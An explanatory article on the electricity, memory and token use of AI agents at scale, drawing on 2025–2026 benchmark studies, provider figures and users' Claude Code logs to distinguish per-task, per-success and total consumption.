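# Would large populations of AI agents be resource-frugal or resource-hungry?

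## What "frugal" and "hungry" mean for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many model calls and tool uses, with little human input between them. Engineers use agents to write and test software, researchers use them to analyse data, and companies have begun to run them in large numbers. In 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicted "billions of these agents", and *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites his forecast as a reason for the law to prepare. Most agents run on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling (often with water) and a type of fast memory that has been in short supply since late 2025. People disagree about whether a large population of agents would be frugal or hungry with these resources, partly because the words are ambiguous and a system can use little by one measure and a great deal by another.

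Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, defines an agent as a model that uses tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Ordinary software sends the goal to the model, whose output names a tool and an action, such as running a command or opening a file. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the record and sends the whole record back to the model. This repeats until the output contains a finished answer. A plain chatbot question needs only one call to the model. For electricity use, the number of calls matters more than whether several agents work together, although OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems in which they do. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather reviewed eight weeks of his own logs and found that 1,138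 typed prompts had set off more than 14,000 model calls, about 12 per prompt.

### Tokens, context and cached text

Language models work on tokens, units of text that average roughly three quarters of an English word. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, give "un-", "break" and "able" as examples. Running a trained model to do work is inference, as opposed to training, the computation that produces the model in the first place. An inference call has two phases. The chips process all the input tokens in parallel (prefill), then generate the output tokens one after another (decode). Fortuna, Hanžel and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Agents Live?*, write the energy of a call as roughly

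energy per call ≈ (input tokens × prefill energy per token) + (output tokens × decode energy per token)

An output token usually costs more than an input token, but agents take in far more tokens than they produce. This is because of the context, meaning everything available to the model in one call, which the AI company Anthropic calls the model's "working memory" in *Context windows*. Each call's input contains all the earlier history, including tool results, so every step lengthens the input of all later steps.

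Suppose a task starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions, each step adds 1,000, and the model rereads everything so far at each step. It takes in 65,000 input tokens over 10 steps and about 5.2 million over 100. The tenfold increase in steps multiplies output by ten but input by nearly eighty, because total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Caching reduces this repeated computation. After a call, the provider can store the intermediate results of processing the context so that the next call can reuse them, which is called a cache read. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the company stores these results for five minutes by default and charges between 2.5% and 10% of the normal input price to reuse them. Agents rely heavily on caching. Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, found that cache reads made up 94.8% of the tokens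 in one engineer's ten weeks of work with a coding agent.

But a low price for cached text doesn't show that it uses little energy. The chips still have to fetch the stored results from memory for every new token they generate. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) tested contexts of up to about 32,700 tokens on a small workstation. The energy used by an uncached call rose with the square of the context length, while the energy used by a cached call rose roughly linearly. Caching therefore saved more energy as the context grew, but cached calls still used some. No provider has published these figures for a large commercial model.

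### Watts, watt-hours and the measurement boundary

A watt is a rate of energy use, and a watt-hour (Wh) is an amount of energy. A 10-watt bulb draws 10 watts whether it is on for a second or a week, and after an hour it has used 10 Wh. Power plants and grid connections have to match the rate, while electricity bills depend mostly on the amount. For a model call, Garland and Heneghan multiply the power of the call's share of the hardware by the call's length in seconds, then divide by 3,600 to get watt-hours. A call that occupies 700 watts' worth of equipment for 30 seconds uses 5.8 Wh.

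That covers only the equipment doing the work at that moment. How much else to include is the choice of measurement boundary, and it explains much of the disagreement between published figures. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, a database of 134 published energy estimates, distinguishes five components:

- the accelerators, the specialised chips that run the model
- the rest of the server around them
- machines that stand idle in reserve
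- cooling and power conversion in the building
- the manufacture of the hardware

Google's energy figures for its Gemini assistant vary widely depending on what is counted. The median text prompt uses 0.24 Wh if everything except manufacturing is included, but 0.10 Wh if only active accelerators are. Part of the gap arises because the lower figure is also based on busier machines in Google's most efficient data centres. Of the 132 estimates in Bahi's database that have an energy value, only one fully counts idle machines.

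The usual measure of building overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, each watt-hour used by the computers adds 0.2 Wh for cooling and conversion losses. The large operators in Bahi's sources have PUEs between 1.09 and 1.27. PUE doesn't count idle reserve machines as overhead, since they are computing equipment too. Garland and Heneghan therefore multiply by another 1.31 to account for uneven demand over the day, networking and spare capacity, though they describe parts of that factor as illustrative assumptions.

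### Five factors that make up the total

With these terms, one identity covers the electricity that a population of agents uses:

**total electricity = number of agents × tasks per agent × tokens per task × energy per token × facility overhead**

A million agents that each complete ten tasks a day, using two million tokens per task, would consume 1,440 megawatt-hours a day, an average draw of 60 megawatts. This assumes 60 Wh per million tokens and an overhead of 1.2. These are round numbers for illustration, but the 60 Wh is close to an average based on published estimates. Bahi reproduces estimates by the analyst Simon Couch, who puts a million cache reads at 39 Wh, a million tokens of fresh input at ten times that, and a million tokens of output at 1,950 Wh. Applied to the mix of tokens that Vartziotis and colleagues recorded, these estimates average about 63 Wh per million. Cache reads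 account for more than half of that energy, even though they use the least per token. Because energy use varies so much between types of token, the average changes when agents work differently, even if the hardware stays the same.

The identity covers only inference, not training or the experiments that precede it. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), those experiments take many times as much computation as the final training run.

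Energy per token is falling fast for a given level of capability, as chips and software improve. Facility overhead is falling too, but PUE cannot go below 1, so an operator already at 1.09 can cut its total energy use by at most about another 8% this way. Meanwhile, the number of agents, the tasks each one receives and the tokens per task are all rising. The International Energy Agency (IEA) likewise describes AI's energy demand as the result of improving efficiency offset by surging uptake and more energy-intensive uses.

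The factors also affect one another. Cheaper tokens make longer tasks affordable, which can lead to a rebound effect, where increased use cancels part of an efficiency saving. Multiplying today's number of agents by a forecast of future energy per token assumes that lower costs won't change how much people use agents.

### Why the number of agents is a weak measure

The first factor is the hardest to pin down in practice, though it looks like the easiest to observe. In early February 2026, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, listed more than 1.6 million registered agents. Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers who inspected the database found only about 17,000 human owners behind them, and that one researcher had told his own agent to register a million accounts. An account uses almost no electricity. The same is true of an agent that is waiting for an email or for tomorrow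 morning, because between calls it amounts to stored text. However, if a server keeps the agent's context ready for the next call, the agent takes up memory that others could use.

Agents also multiply and merge. Arbel and colleagues imagine an agent that starts seventeen copies of itself to fix a home internet connection, and ask whether that makes one agent or eighteen. The answer may matter a great deal for legal liability, but the electricity use is the same either way. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) defines a population more strictly, as active AI systems that can help add others. Machines, processes and model calls do not count as members. This definition suits a study of how populations grow, but it doesn't specify how much each member does.

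Splitting work among more agents can even reduce energy use. In the worked example above, one agent used about 5.2 million input tokens over 100 steps. Five agents that start from the same instructions and take 20 steps each use 1.15 million in total, because none of them builds up a long record. The saving disappears if each agent has to process the others' work. In the tests by Fortuna and colleagues, teams of agents used more energy than a single agent.

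The resources an agent uses per token also depend on how many agents share its server. To generate a token, the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each fills 140 gigabytes. If the server handles one request at a time, the chips must read all 140 gigabytes for each token. If it handles fifty together, one read yields fifty tokens, and each request's share drops to 2.8 gigabytes. The chips must still fetch each agent's context separately. A lone agent on a server therefore uses a lot of resources per token, while one more agent on a busy server adds little until the contexts fill the memory. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2026) estimates that long reasoning and agent queries use more than ten times the energy of ordinary ones, partly because fewer of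 them fit on a server at once.

The number of tokens processed, split by type, is a better guide to resource use than the number of agents, but logs can undercount tokens. Vartziotis and colleagues found that the main log of a coding session recorded only a tenth of the tokens used by the helper agents the session had started.

### Three questions that share one word

People who call AI agents frugal may mean that an agent uses few resources per task, that it uses fewer than a person doing the same work, or that all agents together use few. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true when another is false.

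Suppose an agent completes a data analysis with 150 Wh, about the central estimate from usage logs. That is some 440 times a short chat answer, so per task the agent looks hungry. A person who needs four hours for the same analysis, on a laptop drawing 50 watts, uses 200 Wh for the laptop alone, and next to that the agent looks frugal. Now suppose the analysis has become so convenient that the firm orders ten where it used to order one. The ten take 1,500 Wh, and the total has gone up more than sevenfold even though every single analysis beat the human. (If the person's laptop stays on anyway, the agents' electricity is simply an addition.)

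Published claims also use both per-task and total measures. Melbourne Business School's *AI agents are scaling fast and so is their energy footprint* cites a 2024 study in which AI systems emitted up to 1,500 times less greenhouse gas per page of text than human writers. The article's title refers to total energy use, which can grow even if AI emits less per page than a human writer. Similarly, the IEA reports that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 1% of data centres' current electricity, yet consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025.

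Energy per task can be measured per attempt or per success, and the two differ when agents sometimes fail. An agent that uses 100 Wh per attempt and succeeds half the time needs an average of 200 Wh per success. The literature review *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) suggests that energy per successful task is a more meaningful measure than energy per token, and notes that the energy use of agents "remains largely unexplored".

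A small per-task figure most easily misleads when it is used to estimate total consumption. Garland and Heneghan examine a newspaper article that compared the energy used by a hundred chatbot questions to heating a burrito in a microwave. The article multiplied the median energy per request, but a total should be calculated from the mean. If nine requests take 0.3 Wh each and a tenth takes 30 Wh, the median is 0.3 Wh and the mean is about 3.3 Wh. In their model of university use, the most energy-intensive tenth of requests accounts for about 60% of the electricity. The comparison also left out the additional calls that prompts trigger without the user seeing them. Together, the two errors understate a university's consumption by a factor of about 3.4 at present-day use, and about 15 in a 2030 scenario with heavy use of agents. These modelled results have wide ranges, but both errors make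 the estimate too low.

### From one person's day to gigawatts

A simple rule connects individual use to the power grid. If a billion people each cause E watt-hours of AI electricity use a day, together they use E billion watt-hours, or E gigawatt-hours. Spread over 24 hours, that is an average draw of

**E / 24 gigawatts**

At 24 Wh per person per day, a billion people use an average of one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, or 8.76 terawatt-hours over a year. A hundred million people at 240 Wh each per day also use one gigawatt.

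By Bahi's reference values, five short chat answers a day use 1.7 Wh per person. For a billion people, that is an average draw of 0.07 gigawatts. One agent task per person per day would draw a little over 6 gigawatts. Twenty chat answers and ten agent tasks per person per day would draw 63 gigawatts, close to the average draw that the research firm Gartner projects for all the world's data centres in 2026. Bahi offers these profiles as illustrations of scale, not forecasts, and assumes that efficiency stays at today's level.

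The result is also an average over day and night. If people's agents did all their work within the same eight hours, power draw during those hours would be three times as high, and the grid and the stock of chips would have to meet that peak. The rule is also only as reliable as the agent figures behind it. E. Bahi calls these the least certain in the database because they come from two people's logs and from per-token factors based on other estimates instead of measurements.

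## Laboratory measurements of what an agent task uses

In a laboratory test, researchers give an agent a fixed set of tasks, record every model call and check the answers. They can then repeat a task with a different model or number of agents, for example, and measure how consumption changes. Many of these tests count tokens, because providers of commercial models report token counts with each call. Measuring electricity requires access to the hardware, so energy studies mostly use open-weight models, which anyone can download, on machines the researchers control.

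### Tokens per coding task

The most detailed token counts are for software repair. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source software, each with tests that show whether a fix works. Each model attempted every bug four times, for a total of 16,000 runs. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.2, three versions of Claude Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder.

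A repair took on average about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-turn reasoning question about code, and 1,200 times as many as a conversation about a coding problem. Most of the extra tokens were input. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports that the vast majority of tokens are also input for web-browsing agents.

Cached input also made up the largest part of the bill for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it costs far less per token than output. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) reports a different split for a newer model, Kimi K3, with output making up 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost. The two models are priced differently, and neither price list shows how much electricity each kind of token uses.

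Bai and colleagues also report that some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same task. That is an extreme among thousands of combinations of model and problem. For the average combination, the highest of the four runs used only about twice as many tokens as the lowest. Smékal ran each of 165 set-ups 15 times and found similar variation. The typical spread (a geometric standard deviation of 1.34) implies a ratio of roughly 1.8 between the highest and lowest of four runs.

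In a large population of agents, random variation of this size would mostly average out, but differences between tasks and between models would not. Of the 500 problems, the one that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5.

Using more tokens did not reliably produce better repairs. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each problem by cost, accuracy peaked at an intermediate cost. In the expensive runs, the agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files. The models also did not stop early on problems they could not solve. All eight models solved 230 of the problems and all eight failed on another 100, and they generally used more tokens on the failures. The difference was under half a million tokens per problem for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and about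 two million for Kimi-K2.

Token use was hard to predict for individual tasks. Developers' estimates of how long a repair would take correlated only weakly with token use (a rank correlation of 0.32). The models' forecasts of their own token use reached a correlation of 0.39 at best and were usually too low. An operator can plan capacity from averages over many tasks, but a forecast for a single task is of little use.

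### Why tokens grow faster than steps

The growth in the earlier example follows a simple formula. If every step adds k tokens to the record, the model reads k tokens at the first step, 2k at the second and nk at step n. Over n steps the total is

**k + 2k + … + nk = kn(n + 1)/2 ≈ kn²/2**

With k = 1,000, the total rises 92-fold, from 55,000 tokens over ten steps to 5.05 million over a hundred. It rose nearly 80-fold in the earlier example, where fixed instructions made up part of the input. This growth is quadratic, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the input, although Bai and colleagues call it exponential.

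An agent's token use can grow more slowly than the square of its number of calls, partly because every call also carries a fixed load of instructions and tool descriptions. *FlowPlan* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, repaired in 50 calls and 2.70 million tokens. With the paper's planning method, it needed 17 calls and 0.53 million tokens. Calls fell by a factor of 2.9 and tokens by a factor of 5.1. If tokens grew with the square of calls, they would have fallen by a factor of almost 9.

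Energy use tends to grow more slowly than the number of tokens. Fortuna and colleagues compared agents that carried their history through six rounds with agents that started each round afresh. Carrying the history raised measured energy use by 33% with Qwen2.5-7B and 22% with Llama-3.1-8B, both small models. Six rounds is short for an agent, though, and their equations show how the effect could grow. On a server with few simultaneous requests, generating output uses most of the energy, and output grows only in proportion to the number of steps. On a busy server, each output token takes little energy, so the input, which grows with the square of the number of steps, matters more.

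This holds when each call reprocesses the full record. If one machine handles all the calls and caches the record, new processing grows only in proportion to the number of steps, though reading the cache still takes more resources as the record gets longer.

### Electricity per task

*The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the widely repeated figure that an agent uses 62 to 136 times the energy of a chatbot answer. The team, from the South Korean university KAIST, presented the work at a computer-architecture conference in early 2026. They tested five agent designs on four kinds of task: questions that need facts from several Wikipedia pages, online shopping, mathematics and programming.

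The energy figures cover only the Wikipedia questions and two demanding designs, Reflexion and LATS, at the settings that gave the highest accuracy. In Reflexion, the model reviews its earlier attempts and tries again. In LATS, it explores many lines of reasoning in parallel, with an average of 71 model calls per request across the tests. Both designs ran on two versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.1, with 8 billion (8B) and 70 billion (70B) parameters. The table's last column is the energy per query divided by the share of correct answers.

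| Model and method | Correct answers | Energy per query | Multiple of a chat answer | Energy per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, chat | – | 0.32 Wh | 1 | – |
| 8B, Reflexion | 38% | 41.5 Wh | 130.9 | 109 Wh |
| 8B, LATS | 80% | 22.8 Wh | 71.7 | 28 Wh |
| 70B, chat | – | 2.55 Wh | 1 | – |
| 70B, Reflexion | 67% | 348.4 Wh | 136.5 | 520 Wh |
| 70B, LATS | 82% | 158.5 Wh | 62.1 | 193 Wh |

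These figures cover only the GPUs. The GPUs handled one request at a time, which makes every number in the table high, including the baseline. A chat answer from the 70B model used about ten times as much energy as Google's median Gemini prompt, although Google's figure counts far more of the equipment. The baseline also came from ordinary conversations rather than the Wikipedia questions, so the ratio reflects a change of task as well as a change of method.

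The same paper contains evidence for a much smaller gap. Kim and colleagues also let requests share a GPU and tested ReAct, a simpler design that alternates reasoning with tool use. One GPU running the 8B model could sustain 6.4 chat requests, 2.6 Wikipedia questions or 1.2 shopping tasks per second. If the GPU draws similar power at full load in all three cases, an agent request uses roughly 2.5 to 5 times the energy of a chat request. Much of the difference between 5 and 136 times comes from the extra computation used to improve accuracy, which has diminishing returns. With Reflexion, a 4% gain in accuracy took 8.7 additional seconds at first, but the same gain later took 269.5.

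Kim and colleagues then scaled their results up to data centres, assuming 71.4 million queries a day, or one for each user in a low estimate of ChatGPT's daily audience. Chat answers from the 70B model would draw an average of 7.6 megawatts, LATS 472 megawatts and Reflexion about one gigawatt. At 13.7 billion queries a day, the volume of Google searches, Reflexion would need 199 gigawatts, or about 42% of average US electricity demand.

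They call these estimates conservative because they leave out CPUs, memory, cooling and the larger models that companies use. But the estimates also assume that a global service would handle queries one at a time, as the test setup did, and this error could outweigh the omissions. In their own tests, handling ReAct requests concurrently let a GPU complete 6 times as many on the shopping tasks and 25 times as many on the Wikipedia questions. LATS would probably gain less, since it already sends many calls at once. The 199-gigawatt estimate assumes that everyone uses the most energy-intensive design on underused hardware.

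Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured work closer to what companies use agents for. They metered a whole server with two Nvidia Blackwell GPUs while a 27-billion-parameter model worked on 50 of the SWE-bench faults, one after another. Each task used about 2,989 kilojoules, or 830 Wh, equal to 35 minutes at the server's average draw of 1,406 watts. The GPUs drew 56% of the power. The CPUs drew another 24%, since they stay active while the agent runs commands and tests, and most of the rest went to fans and power conversion. Studies that meter only GPUs can therefore miss more than two fifths of a server's energy use.

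This agent used 63 times as much energy per output token as the same server did when it was busy with chat requests. Most of that gap comes from handling one request at a time. Mathematical reasoning without tools, also run one request at a time, used 32 times as much energy per output token as the busy chat service. The agent used about twice as much as that, partly because it had longer contexts and waited for tools.

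The 830 Wh figure is thus high for a model of this size. The agent produced about 51,000 output tokens per task, which would take only 13 Wh at the busy-chat rate, though that excludes most of the energy for reading long contexts and running tools. A server shared by many agents would probably use between 13 and 830 Wh per task. The central estimate from usage logs, about 150 Wh, is also in that range.

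### Energy per successful goal

Some of this energy goes into attempts that fail. Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *Energy per Successful Goal*, gave eight models a total of 11,621 goals and divided the total energy, including the energy used in failures, by the number of correct results. In one example, an agent failed twice on a logic question before it completed a third attempt. The goal used 487 joules, but metering only the last attempt would have given 159.

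When the researchers made attempts at reasoning goals fail, each failure added about as much energy use as reaching a goal on the first attempt. Energy per model call hardly changed, so reporting only that figure would not have shown the extra energy used.

They also compared agents with a single call to the same model. The agent uses less energy per success only if

**agent's success rate > energy ratio × single call's success rate**

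where the energy ratio is the agent's energy per goal divided by the single call's. An agent that uses ten times the energy can win only where the single call fails more than 90% of the time. In the 41 comparisons where both methods succeeded at least ten times, the single call always won, and the agent used between 1.8 and 51 times as much energy per success. On school mathematics problems, for instance, the model Qwen3 30B solved 48 of 50 in one call and 45 of 50 as an agent, at 4.8 times the energy per success.

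The agent did better than a single model call in all four comparisons on an exact calculation, because it could use a calculator. With the model Mistral 7B, the single call was right in 3 of 30 cases, and the agent used 4% as much energy per correct answer.

Much of the overhead in these tests therefore came from using agents for tasks that didn't need them. Agents can't be compared with a single model response on tasks that require action, such as querying a database or repairing and testing software in a live code base, because a single response can't do them. For such work, the useful comparison is between different agents, or between an agent and a person.

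### Teams of agents

Energy use grows in proportion to the number of agents when each has its own task and hardware, but more slowly when they share servers with spare capacity. When Luo and colleagues raised the load on their server from 1 to 16 chat requests a second, energy per token fell by a factor of 3.2. The savings tapered off as the server filled, and energy per token barely fell between 8 and 16 requests a second.

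Energy grows faster than the number of agents when they read one another's work. If everyone in a team of N agents reads everyone else's messages, the team reads N(N − 1) messages per round, or 90 for ten agents and 870 for thirty. Fortuna and colleagues measured such teams on a busy server and found that energy rose from 130 joules with two agents to 4,400 joules with thirty. The number of agents grew 15-fold and total energy 34-fold, so energy per agent rose from 65 to 147 joules. Total energy grew more slowly than the square of the team size because part of it went to producing output, which grows only in proportion to the team. A larger batch cut energy by 38% for two agents but by only 15% for thirty.

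Larger teams might still be worthwhile if they solved more problems. Fortuna and colleagues tested this on 24 faults in cloud-computing systems, this time calculating energy from token counts instead of metering it. With the model Qwen3.5-9B, a single agent solved 62% of the faults and used 17.4 kilojoules per success, while teams used 29 to 79. Only one type of team beat the single agent's success rate, solving 65% at 2.9 times the energy. With an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, every team solved fewer faults than the single agent and used at least six times as much energy per success. Both models are small, and stronger ones may coordinate better.

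Fortuna and colleagues also cite figures for token use in larger systems. Anthropic reported that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. Multi-agent debate, in which models criticise one another's answers over several rounds, can use 32 to 158 times as many tokens as a single call.

In a large population, the energy used per user depends more on the size of each team than on the total number of agents. Agents that serve different users don't need to read each other's messages, so their total energy use should grow roughly in proportion to the number of users. It would grow faster only if the typical team also became larger or its members exchanged more text.

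### How much energy better design can save

A smaller model can save a lot of energy if it still gets the answer right. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the 8B model with LATS was almost as accurate as the 70B model and used about a seventh of the energy per correct answer. This result depended on the parallel search in LATS. With Reflexion, the 8B model answered only 38% of the questions correctly.

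Very small models can lose their energy advantage when energy is measured per success instead of per goal. Panigrahy and colleagues compared three models on six types of question, each with and without an agent. TinyLlama, with about one billion parameters, used the least energy per goal in 8 of the 12 rankings but the least per success in only 2. On a separate test of multi-step tool use, Granite 8B completed every goal but solved none. It used less energy per goal than two of the three other models, both of which solved more than three quarters of their goals.

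Caching matters most on busy servers. Kim and colleagues found that it shortened an agent's model calls by only 16% on average when the agent had the machine to itself. When many requests competed for one GPU, caching multiplied the number of agent requests the GPU could handle by 5.6 on average, compared with 1.03 for chat. These are gains in speed and capacity, but a server that completes more tasks at similar power also uses less energy per task.

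Memory limits how far batching and caching can go. In *KAIROS*, Yuan, Chowdhury and Talati (2026) ran an average of 17 coding agents at once on a single GPU. Lowering the GPU's clock speed from 1,680 to 900 megahertz cut energy use by about 30% with little loss of performance. Below 900 megahertz, energy use rose sharply. The agents took longer to finish, so more of them were active at once and their stored contexts no longer fitted in memory. The GPU then had to process discarded text again. A control system that adjusts clock speed and the number of agents to the available memory cut average GPU power by 27%.

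This overload is hard to avoid because agent tasks vary so much in length. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the average task took 37 turns, but the longest took 2,518.

Teams can save energy by communicating less. If ten agents report to one coordinator or pass work down a chain, they need about 9 links, instead of the 90 needed when every agent messages every other. Agents can also send only what is new instead of forwarding the full record. Fortuna and colleagues calculate that this cuts the volume of text sent by a factor of 6.5 for a four-agent team over three rounds. Sending text between agents accounted for less than 0.25% of the team's energy, so nearly all the saving comes from the receiving agents having less text to process.

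A single agent can save tokens by planning its work better. Sepidband and colleagues found that, on one set of software bugs, about two thirds of an agent's tokens went into rereading and testing after its first substantial edit. Their method has the agent plan its change on a diagram of the program and stop once the edited code matches the plan. Across six combinations of model and test set, token use fell to between 32% and 94% of the original level, with no significant change in the success rate.

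Users' choices also affect the cost. Smékal found that shortening a detailed task description to a brief statement of the problem raised the cost by 30%, and that the highest reasoning setting cost almost five times as much as the lowest.

Multiplying all these savings together would overstate the total. Caching, for example, reduces the energy used for rereading, so avoiding the same rereading saves less energy on a system with caching than on one without it.

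### From the test bench to commercial services

Benchmark tasks have clear goals and automatic checks, but in ordinary use people change their minds, leave agents running, or ask for work that no test can mark as finished. A benchmark also fixes the number and mix of tasks in advance, while the electricity that real agents use depends heavily on how often people assign long tasks. Researchers can't learn how often that happens from averages over 50 or 500 software faults, however carefully they measure each run.

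Laboratory tests also can't show how efficiently a commercial provider runs its servers. Energy per output token differed by a factor of 63 between a lone agent and a busy chat service on the same machine, a larger gap than most of those between agent designs. Large providers can keep their servers much busier than a researcher who runs one task at a time, but they also keep spare machines for peak demand. To estimate their energy per task, an outsider would need to know how many requests share each chip, how much text comes from the cache and how long machines sit idle.

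Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026) point out in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* that users can measure the energy use of an open-weight model on their own device, or on rented hardware that reports its power, but can only estimate it for a closed model they reach over the internet. As a result, Bai and colleagues have token counts but no energy figures for leading commercial models, while Luo and colleagues have energy figures for a much smaller open-weight model. Researchers have to calculate a commercial agent's energy use by multiplying its token count by an estimated energy per token, as Hausfather and Couch did with their own logs.

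## Usage logs and company figures for agents at work

Google, OpenAI and Mistral have published figures for the energy use or emissions of their chat services, but no large AI company has published energy measurements for its agents. The evidence on agents at work therefore comes mainly from users' logs.

### Energy per chat prompt

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that Google's median Gemini text prompt uses 0.24 Wh. In May 2025 they metered the power supplies of the machines that ran Gemini, added building overhead and divided the total by the number of prompts. Accelerators used 0.14 Wh per prompt, the processors and memory around them 0.06 Wh, and idle machines and building overhead 0.02 Wh each.

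To calculate this median, Google works out the average energy per prompt for each model, ranks the models by that average and reports the value for the model that handles the middle prompt. As with any median, the most energy-intensive prompts, including those for agent tasks, hardly affect the result.

A year earlier the median prompt used 33 times as much energy, or about 8 Wh. Google attributes a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to busier machines. The model improvements include small models trained on the output of larger ones, and designs that use only part of the model for each token. The median prompt may now run on a smaller model than it did a year earlier, so the drop doesn't show that any one model became 33 times as efficient.

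Oviedo and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, reached a similar figure by calculation. In *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, they simulated large open-weight models on busy servers, using

**energy per answer = PUE × server power × output tokens ÷ tokens per second**

Suppose a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws 7.1 kilowatts and generates 2,300 tokens a second, in a building with a PUE of 1.2. A 300-token answer then uses about 1,100 watt-seconds, or 0.31 Wh. That is also the median in the simulations, where half of the answers used between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. For long reasoning, with a median of 5,000 output tokens, energy use rose 13-fold to 3.91 Wh. A service with a billion queries a day would use 1.7 gigawatt-hours a day instead of 0.73 if one query in ten were this long.

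The 13-fold increase is a poor guide to agents because the simulations fix the input at 500 tokens and leave out tool calls. The average model call in Hausfather's log had about 230,000 tokens of context.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query in 2025 without explaining what the figure covers. Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, considers the companies' figures hard to compare because they differ in boundaries and units. Bahi tries to make them comparable by converting them all to a common boundary of servers plus building overhead. Bahi multiplies estimates that count only accelerators by 1.72, and those that count servers but not buildings by 1.13. Tested on Google's narrow figure of 0.10 Wh, the conversion gives 0.17 Wh, still well below Google's broader figure of 0.24 Wh, because it can't correct for how busy the machines were.

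Even so, the evidence on chat is fairly consistent. Five estimates of the energy used for a standard answer from ChatGPT, Gemini or a comparable service lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh, and Bahi's reference value is 0.34 Wh. Ostrovsky gives about 0.6 Wh for a message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

### Two agent logs

In The Climate Brink, Hausfather analysed a log of his Claude Code use from 31 May to 25 July 2026. The agents processed 3.2 billion tokens for his 1,138 prompts. He estimates that this took about 170 kilowatt-hours (kWh), with a range of 70 to 330. That averages 3 kWh per day, or 150 Wh per typed prompt, which is roughly 600 times Google's median for a chat prompt. On the busiest day, several agents worked in parallel on a large geographical analysis and used an estimated 11 kWh.

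Claude Code logs each model response in several lines, and every line repeats the full token count, so adding up the lines would have overstated the token total by a factor of 2.2. Hausfather also found that Claude had counted duplicate files, which doubled the result.

Couch (2026) estimated in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* that a median Claude Code session used 41 Wh, about one-fifteenth of the roughly 600 Wh in Hausfather's median session. Almost all of the gap comes from the amount of work in a session. Couch's median session had 24 model calls and 592,000 tokens, while Hausfather's had more than a hundred calls and around ten million tokens, including those of helper agents. The two estimates are close per million tokens, at 69 Wh for Couch and 60 Wh for Hausfather.

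The gap is also much smaller per day. Couch, who writes software and often runs two or three agents at once, estimates that they use 1.3 kWh on his median day. That equals the energy used by 32 of his median sessions. He probably starts fewer than that in a day, so a few long sessions must account for much of the total.

### From tokens to watt-hours

Couch derived his energy factors from an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. According to that estimate, a prompt of about 100,000 tokens with an answer of 530 tokens uses 40 Wh. Anthropic charges five times as much for an output token as for an input token, and Couch assumed the same ratio for energy. If a million input tokens use x watt-hours, then

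**0.1x + 0.00053 × 5x = 40, so x ≈ 390**

A million output tokens then use 1,950 Wh. Anthropic charged a tenth of the input price for cached tokens, so Couch again scaled energy with price and estimated 39 Wh per million.

The estimate below applies these factors to Hausfather's log, in which 96% of tokens were cache reads and 0.4% were output. It counts the remaining 3.6% as fresh input.

| Type of token | Millions of tokens | Wh per million | Energy |
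|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 3,072 | 39 | 120 kWh |
| Fresh input | 115 | 390 | 45 kWh |
| Output | 13 | 1,950 | 25 kWh |
| Total | 3,200 | | 190 kWh |

The result is close to Hausfather's central estimate of 170 kWh. Cache reads account for 63% of the result, so it depends mostly on how much energy a cached token uses, which no provider discloses. Hausfather considered values from 1% to 25% of the energy of a fresh token. With Couch's other factors unchanged, that range gives totals from about 80 to 370 kWh.

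Hausfather compared three conversion methods, but they are not fully independent because all three count a cached token as about a tenth of a fresh one. That ratio is already in Couch's factors, which the first method uses, and in claude-carbon, a tool that infers energy from token prices. Hausfather added it as his central assumption to the third method, which uses factors from *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper from the climate-software company Watershed.

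Prices are a doubtful guide to energy use. In Fast Company Middle East's *How much energy does agentic AI actually use?*, Hausfather defends them as a rough proxy because energy is a big part of the cost of running the models. (The article misprints his 150 Wh per prompt as 150 kilowatt-hours.) Couch's numbers suggest that energy is a small part of the price. His median day uses $15 to $20 of tokens and an estimated 1.3 kWh, which costs about 22 cents at US household rates. Prices could still follow energy use if both depend on how long a task occupies the chips. But Anthropic now charges as little as 2.5% of the input price for cache reads on some models, and that discount would lower a price-based energy estimate even if actual energy use had not changed.

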